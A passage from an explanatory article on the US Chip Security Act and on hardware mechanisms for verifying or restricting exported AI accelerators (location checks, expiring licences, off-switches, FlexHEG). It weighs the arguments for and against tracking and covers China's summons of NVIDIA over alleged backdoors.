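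Huizenga's amendment would let Commerce accept periodic inspections, timed replies to a landmark, or a statement from a reliable company that it still controls all its chips. An American cloud company with a data centre in Malaysia might therefore avoid technical checks altogether. The amendment covers exported chips designed or marketed for data centres and excludes ordinary CPUs. It doesn't direct Commerce to require location checks that need physical changes to hardware. Commerce could also waive the rules under certain conditions, including if they unduly burdened American competitiveness.

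Rehman, who says she has no legal expertise, thinks the Act is too weak. She argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice, because an owner who expects an inspector can prepare for the visit. She also wants Commerce to keep a record of every exported chip's location and user, which the bill permits but does not require.

In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act without recorded opposition. Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act* gives the vote as 42–0, but Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) describes a voice vote. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the 2027 defence bill. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports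 that the House's final version includes the Act. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the House could vote that week.

The Act was therefore close to passage on 9 December, but both chambers still had to pass the defence bill and the president had to sign it. If the final text keeps the June deadlines and the president signs it in late December, Commerce must report to Congress in July 2027, propose rules in September and impose the requirement by December. Enhanced mechanisms might not become compulsory until about the end of 2030. The bill would also make Commerce require licences for remote access to AI chips, which addresses the rental problem more directly than a location check.

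### Licences that expire

Some proposals would make a chip stop working unless somebody approved its continued use. Reuters reported in 2025 that Representative Bill Foster, who helped develop the Chip Security Act, had originally planned rules to keep unlicensed chips from starting. RAND's *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp, Gonzales et al., 2024) describes a version called offline licensing. The owner would obtain a small signed file for each chip. The chip would check the signature, work for a limited period and then need a new file. It would not need an internet connection, because the owner could deliver the file by hand.

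The chip needs to measure the period in a way its owner can't alter. The owner could change the date on the host, so the chip can count its own clock cycles instead. At 1.8 billion cycles a second, it completes about 14 quadrillion cycles in 90 days, which fits in a 54-bit counter.

Keeping the count when the power is off is harder. If the counter restarted at zero, the owner could switch the chip off and reuse the licence. Recording the count in one-time-programmable fuses would use up 8,760 fuses a year if the chip burned one for every hour of operation. A designer could instead add protected rewritable memory. Another option is to make the chip request a new licence at every start, with a fresh nonce to keep the owner from reusing an old one, but a power cut could then leave a whole data centre waiting for new licences.

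Firmware could perform these checks on some existing chips, but a flaw in that firmware might let an owner skip them. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* therefore proposes thousands of small security circuits spread across the processor. Each would check the licence independently and block essential calculations nearby if the licence had expired. An attacker with a microscope and a laser might disable one circuit, but would have to repeat the job thousands of times. A chip maker would have to include these circuits in a new design, since a firmware update can't add them.

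### FlexHEG

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which would enforce more detailed rules than a licence. A separate "guarantee processor" would monitor the accelerator's instructions and data and block work that broke an agreed rule. A tamper-resistant enclosure would surround both processors and could erase their keys or disable the accelerator if someone tried to open it.

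Suppose several countries agreed that nobody could use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train one model without a safety test. If a developer divided the work equally among 10,000 accelerators, each would perform only 10²² calculations. The guarantee processors would therefore have to exchange signed records and add up the calculations. In principle, their records could be used to show that the developer had obeyed the limit without revealing the model or its training data.

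The group wants the guarantee processor's design and software to be open source, so that every country can inspect them. Updates could require approval from several parties, so that no single company or government could add an off switch. That would address part of the complaint about signing keys, but countries would still have to agree on who could approve an update and what to do in a deadlock.

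| Mechanism | What it needs | Could it work on chips already sold? |
|---|---|---|
| Timed location check | A secret device key, a fast signed reply and nearby landmarks | Probably on some |
| Expiring licence in firmware | Signed firmware and a counter that the owner can't reset | Perhaps on some |
| Embedded off-switches | New circuits throughout the processor | No |
| FlexHEG | A guarantee processor and a tamper-resistant enclosure | Not without adding hardware |

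No company is publicly known to sell a data-centre accelerator with embedded off-switches or a complete flexHEG system. The enclosure may be the hardest part. It would have to withstand attacks by a state that owned many copies and could destroy some to learn how they worked. Technicians would also need to cool and repair the machines without triggering the enclosure's tamper response.

### The case for tracking

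Supporters start from the evidence that smugglers have got controlled chips into China. Grunewald and Fist's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips reached the country in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The wide range shows how uncertain the total is. There are also specific criminal cases. US prosecutors brought the relabelling case in December 2025, and Bloomberg Government reports that a co-founder of Supermicro was indicted in March 2026 for allegedly diverting NVIDIA processors to Chinese buyers.

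A third inquiry concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore-based NVIDIA customer that US prosecutors suspect of involvement in smuggling. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing, according to The Business Times. These are allegations, but together they make it hard to defend NVIDIA chief executive Jensen Huang's May 2025 statement that there was no evidence of AI chip diversion.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, has too few resources to follow chips through many countries and companies, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Location checks could help its inspectors decide where to look. If 500 chips in a shipment of 10,000 stopped responding, they could ask about those 500 first.

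Supporters also argue that tracking would allow more trade. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an American advocacy group, says that without tracking, Commerce must either restrict exports broadly or accept more smuggling. The June amendment asks Commerce to consider looser export rules for chips with security mechanisms. But it only requests recommendations, so a buyer who accepted tracking would have no guarantee of easier access to chips.

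In *The Chip Security Act*, the group replies that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The clause is narrower than that. The July draft and the June amendment both say that nothing in them directs Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The clause doesn't prohibit a company from adding one voluntarily, and the June version also leaves Commerce's other enforcement powers intact. Supporters can fairly say that the Act doesn't require kill switches, but not that it forbids them.

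### The case against

David Reber, NVIDIA's chief security officer, set out the company's objections in an August 2025 post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He argued that building remote control into chips would help hackers and hostile states and damage trust in American technology. He rejected comparisons with features for finding or erasing a lost phone, because those are optional software that the user controls.

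Reber's historical example was the Clipper chip, which the US government proposed in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls while letting officials decrypt them. The chip attached a field to each call that officials could use to recover the call's key. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze found that the field had only a 16-bit check against forgery. About one random forgery in 65,536 would pass, and a computer could find one in under an hour. With a forged field, a user could encrypt calls without giving officials a way to recover the key. The attack didn't expose users' calls, so it is better evidence that such controls can fail than that they endanger owners.

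Remote disabling poses the clearest danger to owners. Somebody has to hold the key that approves licences or shutdown orders, and a thief who obtained it might be able to stop chips in many countries. The attack on Viasat's modems, described earlier, similarly used the owner's own management commands. An attacker could also stop chips without the key by taking the licensing service offline. If 100,000 accelerators had 90-day licences that expired at an even rate, a nine-day outage would stop about 10,000 of them.

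Location checks also create new risks. The code that handles messages from landmarks could contain flaws, and a database of every exported accelerator would be valuable to spies. A timed reply reveals a chip's position only to within hundreds of kilometres, but a record of its owner and registered address could locate it much more precisely.

The chip industry also questions whether the technology works at scale. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, called the Act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026), Foster says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could do it. They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to MIT Technology Review's request for comment. If Foster's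 account is right, the system may still be untested across many countries, but the claim that it is potentially infeasible would be hard to defend.

A foreign customer may object even to a secure and accurate location check. A European ministry or a Gulf cloud company might not want the US government to know where its accelerators are, or might expect later firmware to do more than report location. Such a buyer could turn to a Chinese supplier, but would then depend on that supplier's signing keys.

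### China's summons of NVIDIA

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA over alleged backdoor risks in the H20, an accelerator NVIDIA had designed for China to stay within American export limits. The US government had just agreed to let sales resume after stopping them in April. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions and said American AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It asked NVIDIA to explain the risks and provide evidence.

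NVIDIA replied that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone remotely access or control them. The regulator published no technical evidence of a backdoor, and a proposal to add tracking in future doesn't show that the H20 already had a hidden function. But Chinese buyers couldn't confirm NVIDIA's denial without the firmware's source code, and even if it was true of existing firmware, it didn't cover firmware that NVIDIA might later sign under American law.

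In August, news organisations reported that Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the H20 and that NVIDIA had asked suppliers to pause work on it. In September, the *Financial Times* reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying another NVIDIA chip made for China, the RTX Pro 6000D. China also wanted to support its own chip makers, so these decisions don't show how much its officials feared a backdoor.

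Both governments' suspicions had some basis in American practice. Reuters reported in August 2025 that US officials had secretly placed tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers that they thought might go to China. These were separate devices in the packaging or the servers, so the report is not evidence about NVIDIA's firmware. Smugglers can remove such devices, which is one reason to prefer a check that uses the chip's own key.

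In December 2025 NVIDIA announced Fleet Intelligence, an optional tool for customers to monitor their GPUs, and confirmed to Reuters that it could indicate which country a chip was in. Newsroom America reports that NVIDIA would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling. A smuggler could decline to install it. The tool shows that NVIDIA objects less to measuring a chip's location than to requiring customers to allow it.

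The dispute continued in July 2026. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that senators planned to add the Chip Security Act and two other measures against China to their defence bill. The same week, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported China's protest.

### Which objections apply to location checks?

The gravest objections concern remote disabling. They apply to a location check only if a failed result automatically slows or stops the chip:

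| Objection | Location check that only reports | Remote disabling or expiring licence |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker could stop many chips | No, unless the new code has a flaw that allows it | Yes |
| A government could cut off a foreign user | Not directly | Yes |
| A network failure could interrupt work | No, but it could trigger an inquiry | Yes, if a new licence doesn't arrive in time |
| The system could reveal who has which chips | Yes | Yes, if the issuer links licences to owners |
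| New code could contain flaws | Yes | Yes, with worse consequences |
| Foreign buyers could lose trust | Yes | Yes, probably more |
| Physical attacks could defeat it | Yes, by stealing a device key | Yes, by bypassing the licence check |

The amount of new code a location check needs depends on the design. NVIDIA's GPUs can already sign a nonce for attestation. If they reply fast enough, most of the remaining work could run in host software that the owner can inspect, with no new power over the GPU. If NVIDIA has to write special firmware to speed up the reply, outsiders will have more secret code to worry about.

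The loss of trust is harder to fix through engineering, because a GPU that only reports its location could later receive firmware that also disables it outside approved countries. Congress could replace the clause on kill switches with a ban. Vendors could publish the location code and let owners reject firmware updates by requiring the owner's signature as well as the vendor's. This would help honest foreign buyers, but it would also let smugglers block updates that fix a broken location check.
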